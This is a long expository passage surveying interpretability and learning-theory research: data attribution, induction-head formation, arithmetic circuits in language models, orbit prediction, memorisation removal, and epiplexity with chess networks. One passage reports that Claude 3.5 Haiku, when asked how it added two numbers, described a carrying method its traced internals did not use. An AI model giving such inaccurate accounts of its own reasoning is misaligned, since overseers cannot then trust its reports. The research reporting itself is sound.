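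Redundancy is a problem even for methods that use real retraining. Suppose two documents contain the same fact, and a model learns it from either one. Removing one document changes nothing, so each seems irrelevant by itself, but removing both destroys the knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method called datamodels, which trains many networks on random subsets of the data and fits a linear formula for the output:

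output ≈ *b* + *c*₁*s*₁ + *c*₂*s*₂ + …

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if example *i* was in the subset and 0 if not. If each of the two documents has an even chance of inclusion, and the output is 1 when the model has the fact and 0 when it doesn't, the best fit is *b* = 0.25 with a coefficient of 0.5 for each document. This fit correctly shows that both documents matter, but it predicts an output of 0.25 with neither document and 1.25 with both, when the true outputs are 0 and 1. A method called TRAK takes less computation. It treats each trained network as approximately linear and gets results of similar quality from only a few of them.

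Other researchers have tested the importance of procedures by adding them to the training data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained models on the output of simple algorithms and formal languages, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. It reports that training on one of these languages, which consists of balanced brackets, raised the models' accuracy from 10% to 98% on a test of finding an item in a long context. Strings of brackets contain no facts that could help with this test, so the models must have learned something more general. These experiments make it more plausible that training on procedures can produce reusable skills, though they don't show that the models of Ruis and colleagues learned to calculate slopes from documents about slopes. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) looks for the parts of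 the network that hold such skills.

### From a circuit back to its training data

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) start with a known circuit and search for the training examples that produced it. Their main example is the induction head, a part of a language model that copies patterns from earlier in a text. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B.

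They changed the influence function in two ways. Instead of the log-probability of an answer, *f* measures how well the head does its copying. They also calculate the slopes and the Hessian only for the weights *h* that belong to the head:

influence of *z* on the head = −∇ₕ*f*ᵀ *H*ₕ⁻¹ ∇ₕ*L*(*z*)

The researchers calculated this score for every training text from the period when induction heads form in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Then they repeated that part of the training with altered data, using models with 14 million to 160 million weights. When they removed the texts with the highest scores, at most 10% of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly. Adding copies of those texts made the heads form sooner. Removing or copying the same number of random texts made almost no difference.

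Many of the most influential texts were highly repetitive, including XML and LaTeX code and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". This makes sense for a circuit that copies repeated patterns, but a person choosing good training data might well have thrown these texts away.

Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the beginning. This ability improved when they changed the training data to strengthen the induction heads and got worse when they changed it to weaken them. Other researchers had already found that disabling induction heads in trained models made them worse at learning from examples in a prompt. Changing the data and changing the circuit therefore had similar effects, which is good evidence that the two kinds of explanation converge on this behaviour. It isn't conclusive, because the altered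 data might also have affected in-context learning in some other way.

However, removing the influential texts mainly changed the timing of the heads' appearance, and the models eventually reached similar levels with or without them. The heads continued to develop even when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the texts in the period they studied. So the influential texts explain the timing well, but not why the model has induction heads. As with the sums modulo 113, the heads seem to depend on a regularity found throughout the data.

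A further experiment supports an explanation in terms of regularities. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential texts and write programs to generate new texts with the same patterns. Adding the new texts raised the heads' scores at the end of the period by about 10% to 16%. Patterns from the smallest model raised the largest model's score from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns from the largest model itself raised it only to 0.521. The explanation therefore led to correct predictions about texts that had never been in the training data and about models of other sizes. But the researchers retrained only models with up to 160 million weights. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, they only inspected the texts with the highest scores.

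### From the data through the loss landscape

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, propose a more general connection between data and circuits. They picture each setting of the weights as a point in a landscape, with the loss as its height. The data shape the landscape, training moves the network through it, and where the network ends up determines its internal structure and how it handles new inputs. They are concerned with AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Developers mostly pursue alignment by choosing training data, so they control the resulting structures only indirectly.

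Their main mathematical tool is singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. It considers all the settings of the weights near a solution and adds up how well each one accounts for the data. For *n* examples, the negative logarithm of this total is approximately

*n* · (average loss) + *λ* · ln *n*

The number *λ*, the local learning coefficient, is low for a solution in a broad, flat basin, where many nearby weight settings work almost equally well. The formula resembles a two-part code, in which *λ* · ln *n* is the length of the solution's description. A solution in a flat basin has a shorter description because its weights can be specified roughly. DeMoss and colleagues used the same idea when they blurred weights before compressing them.

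Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 per example and a *λ* of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.50 and a *λ* of 100. With 10,000 examples, the totals are about 5,190 and 5,920, so the theory favours the simple solution even though it fits the data less well. It favours the complex solution only after about 104,000 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution might not be the one the developers intended.

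This theory describes an ideal statistical learner that weighs all possible settings, whereas gradient descent follows one path and may not end at the most probable setting. The researchers acknowledge this but say the theory has been a useful guide in experiments. Another limitation is that *λ* is a single number, so two networks could have the same *λ* but compute their answers by different steps.

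To connect the landscape to particular parts of a network, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure what they call susceptibilities. They choose a component *C*, such as an attention head, and a quantity *φ* that depends on its weights. Then they estimate how the average of *φ* over nearby settings of the weights would change if the training data contained slightly more of something, such as computer code or legal text:

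susceptibility of *C* = d⟨*φ*⟩/d*h* at *h* = 0

Here *h* is the size of the shift in the data, and the brackets stand for the average, which gives more weight to settings with a lower loss. Like an influence function, this is the rate at which something inside the network responds to a small change in the data. But it doesn't require the loss to have a single lowest point, which is one of the assumptions that fail in neural networks.

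In a transformer with 3 million weights, attention heads responded differently to the same shifts. Sorting the heads by their responses separated circuits that earlier researchers had identified. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the method to finer patterns in the data. If two contexts have similar continuations in the data, the network's components should respond to them similarly. *Patterning* (2026) runs the calculation backwards, solving for a change in the data that would produce a desired change in the network's structure.

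If this worked reliably, it would be strong evidence of convergence, because a researcher could choose a circuit and then create it through the data. But a susceptibility is a first-order estimate, so it is most trustworthy for small shifts in the data and may not predict the effect of removing a whole kind of text.

### Understanding the training instead of the result

Some researchers doubt that either circuits or training examples can usefully explain a trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people understand networks best through how they train them. A few pages of code specify the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, and someone who understands the code can adapt it to new problems. The trained weights can also be inspected in full, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they understood how such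 a network tells a cat from a dog. They therefore agreed with Guest's group that engineers understand what they built, but did not agree that only the data remain unknown.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that no short description of a network that performs well can be complete. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, couldn't readily be reduced below about 100,000 weights. Lillicrap and Kording think the reason is that the world is full of particulars, and a network has to contain many of them to perform well, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

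This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole network, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation of one of its circuits, such as an induction head. It also counts against data-centred explanations, since, as Lillicrap and Kording admit, a person who heard every image and label in a training set read aloud wouldn't understand the whole network. The training code is too general to explain much by itself, because the same learning rule can produce a lookup table, a Clock or a Pizza.

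They also criticised the comparison with statistical physics, which Zakai later used. A gas has a simple description in terms of temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, but each cell in a brain may be unique. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful about the comparison. They point out that researchers can record every weight and every update during training, so the difficulty is complexity rather than lack of access. They want a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that predicts overall quantities without tracking every weight. Scaling laws already do this for a model's loss, which they predict from its size and the amount of training data.

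Such a theory wouldn't identify the circuits in a particular network, but Simon and colleagues expect it to support the people who do, as physics supports biology. For example, it might predict when a circuit will form under a given mix of data, which Chen and colleagues could find out only by retraining. But Simon and colleagues also expect the theory to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. These may include networks trained on modular addition, whose circuits researchers understand best.

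## Networks that mix stored cases with general procedures

A network trained only on sums modulo 113 ends up with one method for computing them. A language model learns arithmetic from scattered examples in ordinary text, along with quotations, telephone numbers and grammar. Researchers who examined the internals of several language models found neither a table of sums nor the method taught in school.

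### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four downloadable models with 6 billion to 70 billion weights, using short problems in all four basic operations, such as 226 − 68. To find the parts that matter, they replaced each part's activity, one part at a time, with its activity on a different problem. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position in the text, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers are enough for most of the model's performance.

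Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules. One neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one of the numbers in the problem, such as being even. No single rule gives the answer 158, but a rule for results from 150 to 180 and a rule for results ending in 8 together leave only 158, 168 and 178. A few more overlapping rules would leave one number. The researchers call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics".

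To check that the rules matter, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. The drop was only partial because each answer depends on several rules. In a small sample of Llama 3 8B's answers, the wrong ones had slightly more matching rules than the right ones, but the rules' combined support for the correct number was weaker.

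Pythia-6.9B's developers published versions of the model from throughout its training. In the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, the rules were already the main mechanism. In modular addition, rules had replaced a table, but the researchers found no sign of this in Pythia-6.9B, though they didn't examine versions from before the model could calculate.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models use something between memorisation and a robust algorithm. This method seems closer to a general algorithm as defined here, because its rules also apply to problems the model has never stored. For example, the rule for results from 150 to 180 covers about 26,000 different subtractions of numbers up to 1,000.

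### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B. They concentrated on addition, with numbers from 0 to 99, and tried a few other tasks for comparison. They found that the models represent a number *a* by its size and by its position on four circles:

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

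The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the whole shape is called a generalised helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, they ran the model on one sum and replaced its representation of the first number with that of another number. This raised the score of the answer to the new sum by as much as 8.34. Inserting the helix formula's version of the new number instead raised the score by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix worked less well on some other tasks. When the model had to multiply by 1.5, the helix scored 5.16 and the statistical summary 6.65, so GPT-J's representation of numbers probably has some structure that the formula leaves out.

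In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for *a* + *b*, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this process as the Clock, the rotation algorithm from modular addition, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. Their evidence shows that the model represents the sum before it answers, but not whether it computes the sum by rotation.

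### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, computes 36 + 59. They built a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers out of 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognisable thing, and then followed which features influenced which.

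The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but nothing in the traced paths resembled that method.

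The second path uses a lookup table, since the model has memorised the sums of pairs of final digits. But the table has only 100 entries and covers all 10,000 sums of two numbers up to 99. The imaginary machine that added three digits with 290 stored results also reused small tables in a longer procedure.

The model also uses the table outside arithmetic. The feature for 6 + 9 is active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where volume 36 appeared in 1995. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so adding the final digits, 9 and 6, shows that it ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. We would not expect that particular error if the model had only memorised the citation.

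These tracings are hypotheses about the real model, because the replacement copies it imperfectly. The researchers say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present the successes.

### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two papers describe different levels of detail. Nikankin and colleagues describe individual neurons, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the numbers those neurons take as input. A neuron that takes its input from the circle with period 2 will appear to follow a rule for even numbers. One that responds to half of the circle with period 100 will be active for about 50 consecutive sums, or fewer if its threshold is higher, so it will appear to follow a rule for a range. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a sum of periodic waves largely fits the activity of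 GPT-J's most important neurons. Anthropic's two paths are also consistent with this account, since the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the line and the largest circle give the rough size.

Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a similar mechanism in a model that calculates months. The model does separate additions on circles of period 2, 5 and 10. Those periods determine only the last digit, so the model needs other information to distinguish 14 from 24.

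Researchers still disagree over whether the neurons act independently or in a sequence, with the sum as an intermediate result. Nikankin and colleagues think an unordered collection of rules explains most of the accuracy and that wave patterns are only part of the mechanism. But in Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments, inserting a helix for *a* + *b* at the last position restored much of the right answer's score. That is good evidence for an intermediate result, at least for sums of numbers below 100. It doesn't show that the same holds for division or larger numbers. In the four-operation study, about 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation.

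The models may also differ in how they add. Kantamneni and Tegmark found weaker evidence for the helix of the sum in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two, and they accept that the Clock could be one of several methods working together. These models read a number such as 226 as a single token, and a model that reads one digit at a time would need some other way to combine the digits. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) describes a small network, trained only to add six-digit numbers, that learned algorithms the researchers could work out. They copied its weights into a larger network and trained that network mostly on subtraction, and it reused the addition circuits for both operations.

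All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Their mistakes are useful for finding out how they work but don't show how well newer models calculate.

### Orbits without forces

A procedure can work on new cases and still miss the law behind them. Kepler could predict the planets from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton explained the same orbits by a force that also applies to many other problems:

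*F* = *G* · *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which kind of knowledge a network gets from orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999.

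Someone who knows Newton's law needs very few examples to learn a task that depends on it. To test whether the network had learned the law, the researchers trained it further to output the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. Its predictions for the other 99% were poor.

They repeated this with 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's answers. Five samples gave five different formulas, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). They also tested a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and based each prediction on the two most similar examples. For this method, the same search found Newton's law all five times. The method does little more than look up stored examples, but it compares them by the right quantities, which the network apparently didn't do.

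In a smaller experiment, three language models from 2025 also made mostly poor predictions. The prompts included 10 of the 450 force values for each solar system, without labeling them as forces. The result is weak evidence about language models in general, because the test was small and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

One objection is that the orbits lack information the task requires. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so no network could work out that mass, or the strength of the force, from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by adding two force values from each test system to the extra training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does reveal their masses, and again got a wrong formula. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the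 planet's mass made no difference. The objection therefore casts some doubt on the five strange formulas but not on the overall result.

A better objection is that the training did not require the network to calculate forces. The researchers calculated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which describes motion along an ellipse. A network that recognises the ellipse and continues it can predict every position without calculating a force, and that method would be a general algorithm for orbits.

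In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found evidence that networks can do this. They first blamed the original network's failure on its input, which represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. The network had learned the order of these symbols so roughly that a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Because it couldn't measure distance, it couldn't calculate a force that depends on it. They trained new networks on ordinary decimal coordinates, adding noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to handle their own errors.

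What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they had access to. The table gives the *R*² for predicting each kind of quantity from the network's activity, where 1 means a perfect prediction.

| Positions visible | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With only two positions, a network has to use something like

next position ≈ 2 · current − previous + acceleration · (time step)²

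and the acceleration comes from the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow it, which gave better predictions over long periods. As with the Clock and the Pizza, the network's design decided between two procedures that both fit the data.

This doesn't completely answer the original study. Liu and colleagues used probes, which can find information that a network never uses, and they didn't change the network's internal representation of the forces to see whether its predictions changed to match. Their sun also had the same mass in every system, so the force on a given planet depended only on its position. Still, their results cast doubt on the idea that a network that fails to learn Newton's law has no general procedure.

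The original study's experiments with the board game Othello support the same conclusion. Networks trained to predict moves nearly always chose legal ones. When the researchers trained them further to reproduce the board, the networks often got squares wrong, but the incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. The networks had learned the distinctions that their training rewarded. This knowledge also helped with another task. A transformer trained on Othello moves then learned to identify which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

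### Removing memorised text from the weights

If stored cases and general procedures used different weights, researchers could delete one and keep the other. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate them by how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in different directions.

The loss on a memorised text rises steeply when the weights change in certain directions, but these directions differ from text to text. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 texts. One direction matters for all of them, with a curvature of 2 for each, and another matters for only one text, with a curvature of 100. Averaged over all the texts, the curvature is 2 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. Memorised material should therefore lie in the directions where the average loss is flattest.

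For a layer with a table of weights *W*, the researchers estimate the curvature from two sets of statistics. One describes which patterns of activity *v*ⱼ come into the layer and how strong they are, written *μ*ⱼ. The other describes which changes to its output *u*ᵢ affect the loss and how much, written *λ*ᵢ. They then rewrite the layer as a sum of components:

*W* = sum of *C*ᵢⱼ · *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, where *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*W**v*ⱼ

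The estimated curvature of each component is *λ*ᵢ*μ*ⱼ. The method keeps the highest-curvature components that together make up a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't need a list of the texts to remove.

They applied it to OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data are public. They counted a text as memorised if the model, given its first 64 tokens, could reproduce the next 48 exactly. At one layer, the flattest half of the directions was 23% more active on memorised text than on other text, while the most curved tenth was 26% more active on the other text. An image classifier that had to memorise random labels for a tenth of its training pictures showed a similar pattern.

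Removing the flattest components from the language model affected its abilities differently:

| Ability | After the removal |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | Largely suppressed |
| Recalling facts | Worse |
| Arithmetic | Worse |
| Finding facts in a supplied text | Preserved |
| Logical reasoning | Preserved, and sometimes better |

Compared with an earlier method that trains on examples of what to remove, the edit suppressed far more memorised text that nobody had singled out, and it did less damage to the prediction of ordinary text.

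Arithmetic's reliance on flat directions does not show that the model does arithmetic from memory. The curvature depends on how much of the data uses a direction, and few texts contain sums, so even a general adding circuit would lie in directions that look flat on average. Arithmetic also leaves little room for error, since a slightly disturbed calculation can give the wrong digit. Merullo and colleagues therefore say that arithmetic relies on specialised directions, whether or not the model has memorised the particular sums. Both the narrow rules and the small digit table would fit that description.

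*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a related limit in image generators. It measured how the loss curves as the image changes, rather than as the weights change. This measure could show when a network as a whole had started memorising, but not how many copies of a particular image were in its training data. To study individual images, the paper instead measured how the loss on an image changes when that image is left out of training.

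### A lookup table beside the network

Designers can also separate stored cases from general procedures before training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this with Engram, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). Fixed patterns, such as names and set phrases, need no calculation, so Engram adds a large table where the network can look them up. The rest of the network is a mixture-of-experts model, a common design for large language models in which each token uses only some of the weights.

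DeepSeek trained four models on the same 262 billion tokens. It derived Engram-27B from a mixture-of-experts model with 27 billion weights, so that any difference between their results would come from the lookup table. Engram-40B has the same main network as Engram-27B and uses the same amount of computation, but its table is larger. The table holds 18.5 billion of the model's 39.5 billion weights, so nearly half of the model is a lookup table by design.

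Engram shows that developers can build storage and computation as separate parts of one language model and enlarge only the storage, which is a table. However, training can still put memorised passages in the main network, and a table entry can supply an ingredient for a general procedure, as the entry for 6 + 9 does in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The share of weights in the table is therefore not a measure of how many answers come from memory. To measure that, researchers would have to switch off the table and see how much performance drops on each task.

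### Measuring the share for each task

A network can rely on storage for one task and on a general procedure for another, so any measurement has to be made task by task. It can start from the accuracy on the same questions when their answers were in the training data, *p*(in), and when they were not, *p*(out). The share of correct answers that depend on having stored the case is then

(*p*(in) − *p*(out)) / *p*(in)

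Suppose a model gives the right telephone number for 90% of the restaurants in its training data, but for only 5% when retrained without those numbers. The share of its accuracy that depends on having seen the answers is then about 94%. If the same model gets 95% of sums right when they were in the data and 90% when they weren't, the share for addition is about 5%. The retraining has to leave out every copy of the answers being tested.

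This measure counts even a narrow rule as general if it covers the missing question. Removing larger groups of questions shows how far the rule reaches. If an experimenter left every sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 out of training, a network that relied on a table of final digits would have no entry for them, but a network that had learned to rotate around a circle of period 10 could still get them right. Plotting accuracy against the size of the missing group would therefore be more informative than reporting a single percentage.

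Retraining a large model this way is too expensive, so researchers would have to switch off parts of it instead and compare the damage on each task. This comparison can also mislead when two methods lead to the same answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas activates features for Texas, which then lead to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento, so the model does use the intermediate step. But it also has a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. If either path is enough by itself, switching off only one doesn't change the answer, just as removing one of two documents that contain the same fact doesn't remove the fact.

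## Networks whose knowledge was not in a dataset

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero (2017) learned without any human games, so there was no existing dataset to leave examples out of. Its developers supplied the rules and a training program, and it played millions of games against itself until it was stronger than any human player.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these numbers to choose which lines of play to explore, and it usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the moves the search selected and the results of the games. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

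### What AlphaZero's weights compress

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes. The training algorithm is also short, but the network has tens of millions of weights. Even ten million weights, at two bytes each, take up 20 megabytes, about 40,000 times as much as 500 bytes of rules.

The weights are valuable because they hold results of the search, meaning which moves turned out well once the program had explored the replies. The network can often judge in a single pass what the search had to work out by exploring many positions. The weights can't just be a compressed copy of the rules, which are already built into the search. They could more plausibly be a compressed copy of the games, since training fit the weights to them, but the early games were close to random play, and an accurate record of them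 would be useless.

Guest's group could fairly call these results data, because the program records positions and trains on them. But nobody could have collected these data without running the algorithm that produced them.

The rules already determine the best move in every position. A short program called minimax could find it by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards, but this would take an impossibly long time. AlphaZero's weights have a low Kolmogorov complexity, since the rules, the training program and the random seed are enough to reproduce them exactly. By that measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues object to this conclusion because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing time.

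### Structure and noise for a limited observer

Their alternative starts from a two-part code with a time limit. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within *T* steps, and let *Q* be the one that minimises

length of the program + expected value of log₂(1/probability of *X*)

If there is a tie, the shortest program wins. The two parts of the minimum then get separate names:

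epiplexity *S* = length of *Q*

time-bounded entropy *H* = expected value of log₂(1/*Q*(*X*))

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the structure that an observer with a fixed amount of computing time can learn. Time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to that observer. A million coin flips have an entropy of a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give heads and tails equal probability. A string that repeats 01 has almost no entropy or epiplexity.

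A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string, shows why the time limit matters. Suppose it stretches a 256-bit seed into a million-bit string. The string's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole string. But if the generator is secure, no reasonably fast program can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. The time-bounded entropy is therefore close to a million bits, and the epiplexity is close to zero. Finzi and colleagues prove this assuming that secure generators exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved.

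So computation can create apparent randomness. Their theorem about structure is much weaker. It guarantees only that the epiplexity of some data grows with the logarithm of the data's length, and they admit that natural data seem to have far more. The evidence that computation creates large amounts of learnable structure is therefore mostly experimental.

### Estimating epiplexity from the loss curve

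Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers train neural networks instead. They estimate the description length of a trained network by its regret, the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large only when the loss falls substantially over a long period of training. The researchers try networks of many sizes and use the one with the shortest two-part code within the computing budget.

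They give two reasons why this estimate isn't rigorous. First, it subtracts one code length from another, and since both are only upper limits on the shortest possible codes, the difference needn't be an upper limit on anything. Second, the argument behind it shows that a short program for the weights exists, but not that the program would finish in time. They therefore developed a second method, requential coding, in which a student network trains on samples from a teacher network. The number of bits each step adds to the code depends on how much the two networks' predictions differ. This method gives an explicit code for the student's weights, but it is usually two to ten times slower than the first. The estimates from the loss curve were typically several times larger than those from requential coding, although the two methods mostly ranked datasets in a similar order.

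### Three rules for a row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Finzi and colleagues ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained transformers to predict the last row from the first. They estimated both quantities for a test set of 100 million tokens.

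| Rule | Next value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, the pattern moves along the row. If the ends of the row are joined, the last row is the first one shifted by 48 places, and the networks learned this quickly. They made no progress on rule 30. They improved slowly throughout training on rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide. The three rules are equally long, so the length of the generating program can't explain the difference.

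These results measure what transformers can extract from the data by gradient descent, rather than the data's epiplexity and entropy as strictly defined. The definition allows any program within the time limit, including one that applies the rule 48 times. With one token per cell, that takes about 5 billion updates for the whole test set. Running a network takes about two operations per weight for each token, so even a network with a few thousand weights needs far more computation. By the strict definition, all three datasets should therefore have almost no epiplexity and almost no entropy, given the first rows. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture as a source of error, but they expect it to make little difference in most cases.

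Another of their experiments shows how much the form of the program matters. They ran rule 54 for 64 steps and had some networks write out every fourth row on the way to the last. Above a certain amount of compute, these networks suddenly had the shortest two-part code, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the networks had learned to apply the rule itself. Below that amount, networks that predicted the last row directly did better, but they needed a more complex program. Writing out only two, four or eight rows gave no advantage.

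Chess is a more convincing example than the automata, since no amount of practical computing time makes minimax affordable for the full game.

### Learning more than the generator contains

To predict data, a learner may need steps that the program that produces the data never carries out. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader trying to predict the murderer's name has to work it out from the clues.

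Finzi and colleagues built a simple version with rule 30, using 32 cells and four steps. They hid the first *h* cells of the starting row, with *h* from 0 to 5, and trained networks to predict the final row one cell at a time. The program that generates the data only applies the rule and blanks out some cells, but the network has to infer the hidden cells from the earlier cells of the final row.

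The loss fell to *h* bits per row, the lowest possible value. With five hidden cells, for example, there are 32 equally likely starting rows, and identifying one takes five bits. The training needed to reach this level grew exponentially with *h*, which suggests that the networks tried all possible starting rows and eliminated those that didn't fit. Estimated epiplexity also grew with *h*. The researchers suspect that there is no general limit to how much longer the learner's program can be than the generator's, but they haven't proved it.

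This seems to conflict with the rule that deterministic processing adds no information. For a function *f*, that rule has three versions:

*H*(*f*(*X*)) ≤ *H*(*X*)

*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*

*I*(*f*(*X*); *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*)

Here *H* is Shannon entropy, *K* is Kolmogorov complexity, and *I* is the information that the data carry about some outside source *W*. All three statements remain true. AlphaZero could learn only consequences of the rules from self-play, so it couldn't learn which openings human players prefer. An observer with unlimited time could derive those consequences without AlphaZero, but the weights can still save a real person or machine an enormous amount of work.

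### Playing chess without a search

AlphaZero normally searches before it moves. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) tested how well a network could play without searching. The training data came from Stockfish 16, a conventional chess engine, which scored every legal move in 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. Stockfish spent about a twentieth of a second on each of the 15 billion scores, which would have taken 8,864 days without parallel processing. The largest network, with 270 million weights, learned to predict these scores from the position alone. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level.

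This network could store about 0.06 bits per score if it held the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues estimated. It also did well on new positions, so it can't have relied on a table of scores. The positions came from human games, but Stockfish computed the scores by searching. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes this kind of training as distilling a search algorithm into a transformer.

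The network may still judge positions differently from the search. The same work also reports training other chess transformers and shows one of them recognising a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break down. According to that work, the top search-based engines miss such ideas.

What a network learns also depends on how the games are presented. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same Lichess games in two orders, with either the moves or the final board first. The board-first order is harder, because the network has to infer how the game reached that board. It gave a higher loss but also a higher estimated epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had seen the board first were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

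### Looking ahead inside the network

Researchers have looked for signs of calculation inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's principles. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) notes that distributed contributors train it continuously. One of its newer networks, BT4, has 15 layers and treats the board as a sequence of 64 squares. Without any search, BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2,100, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). That is a weak test of grandmaster strength, since grandmasters are usually rated about 2,500 or more.

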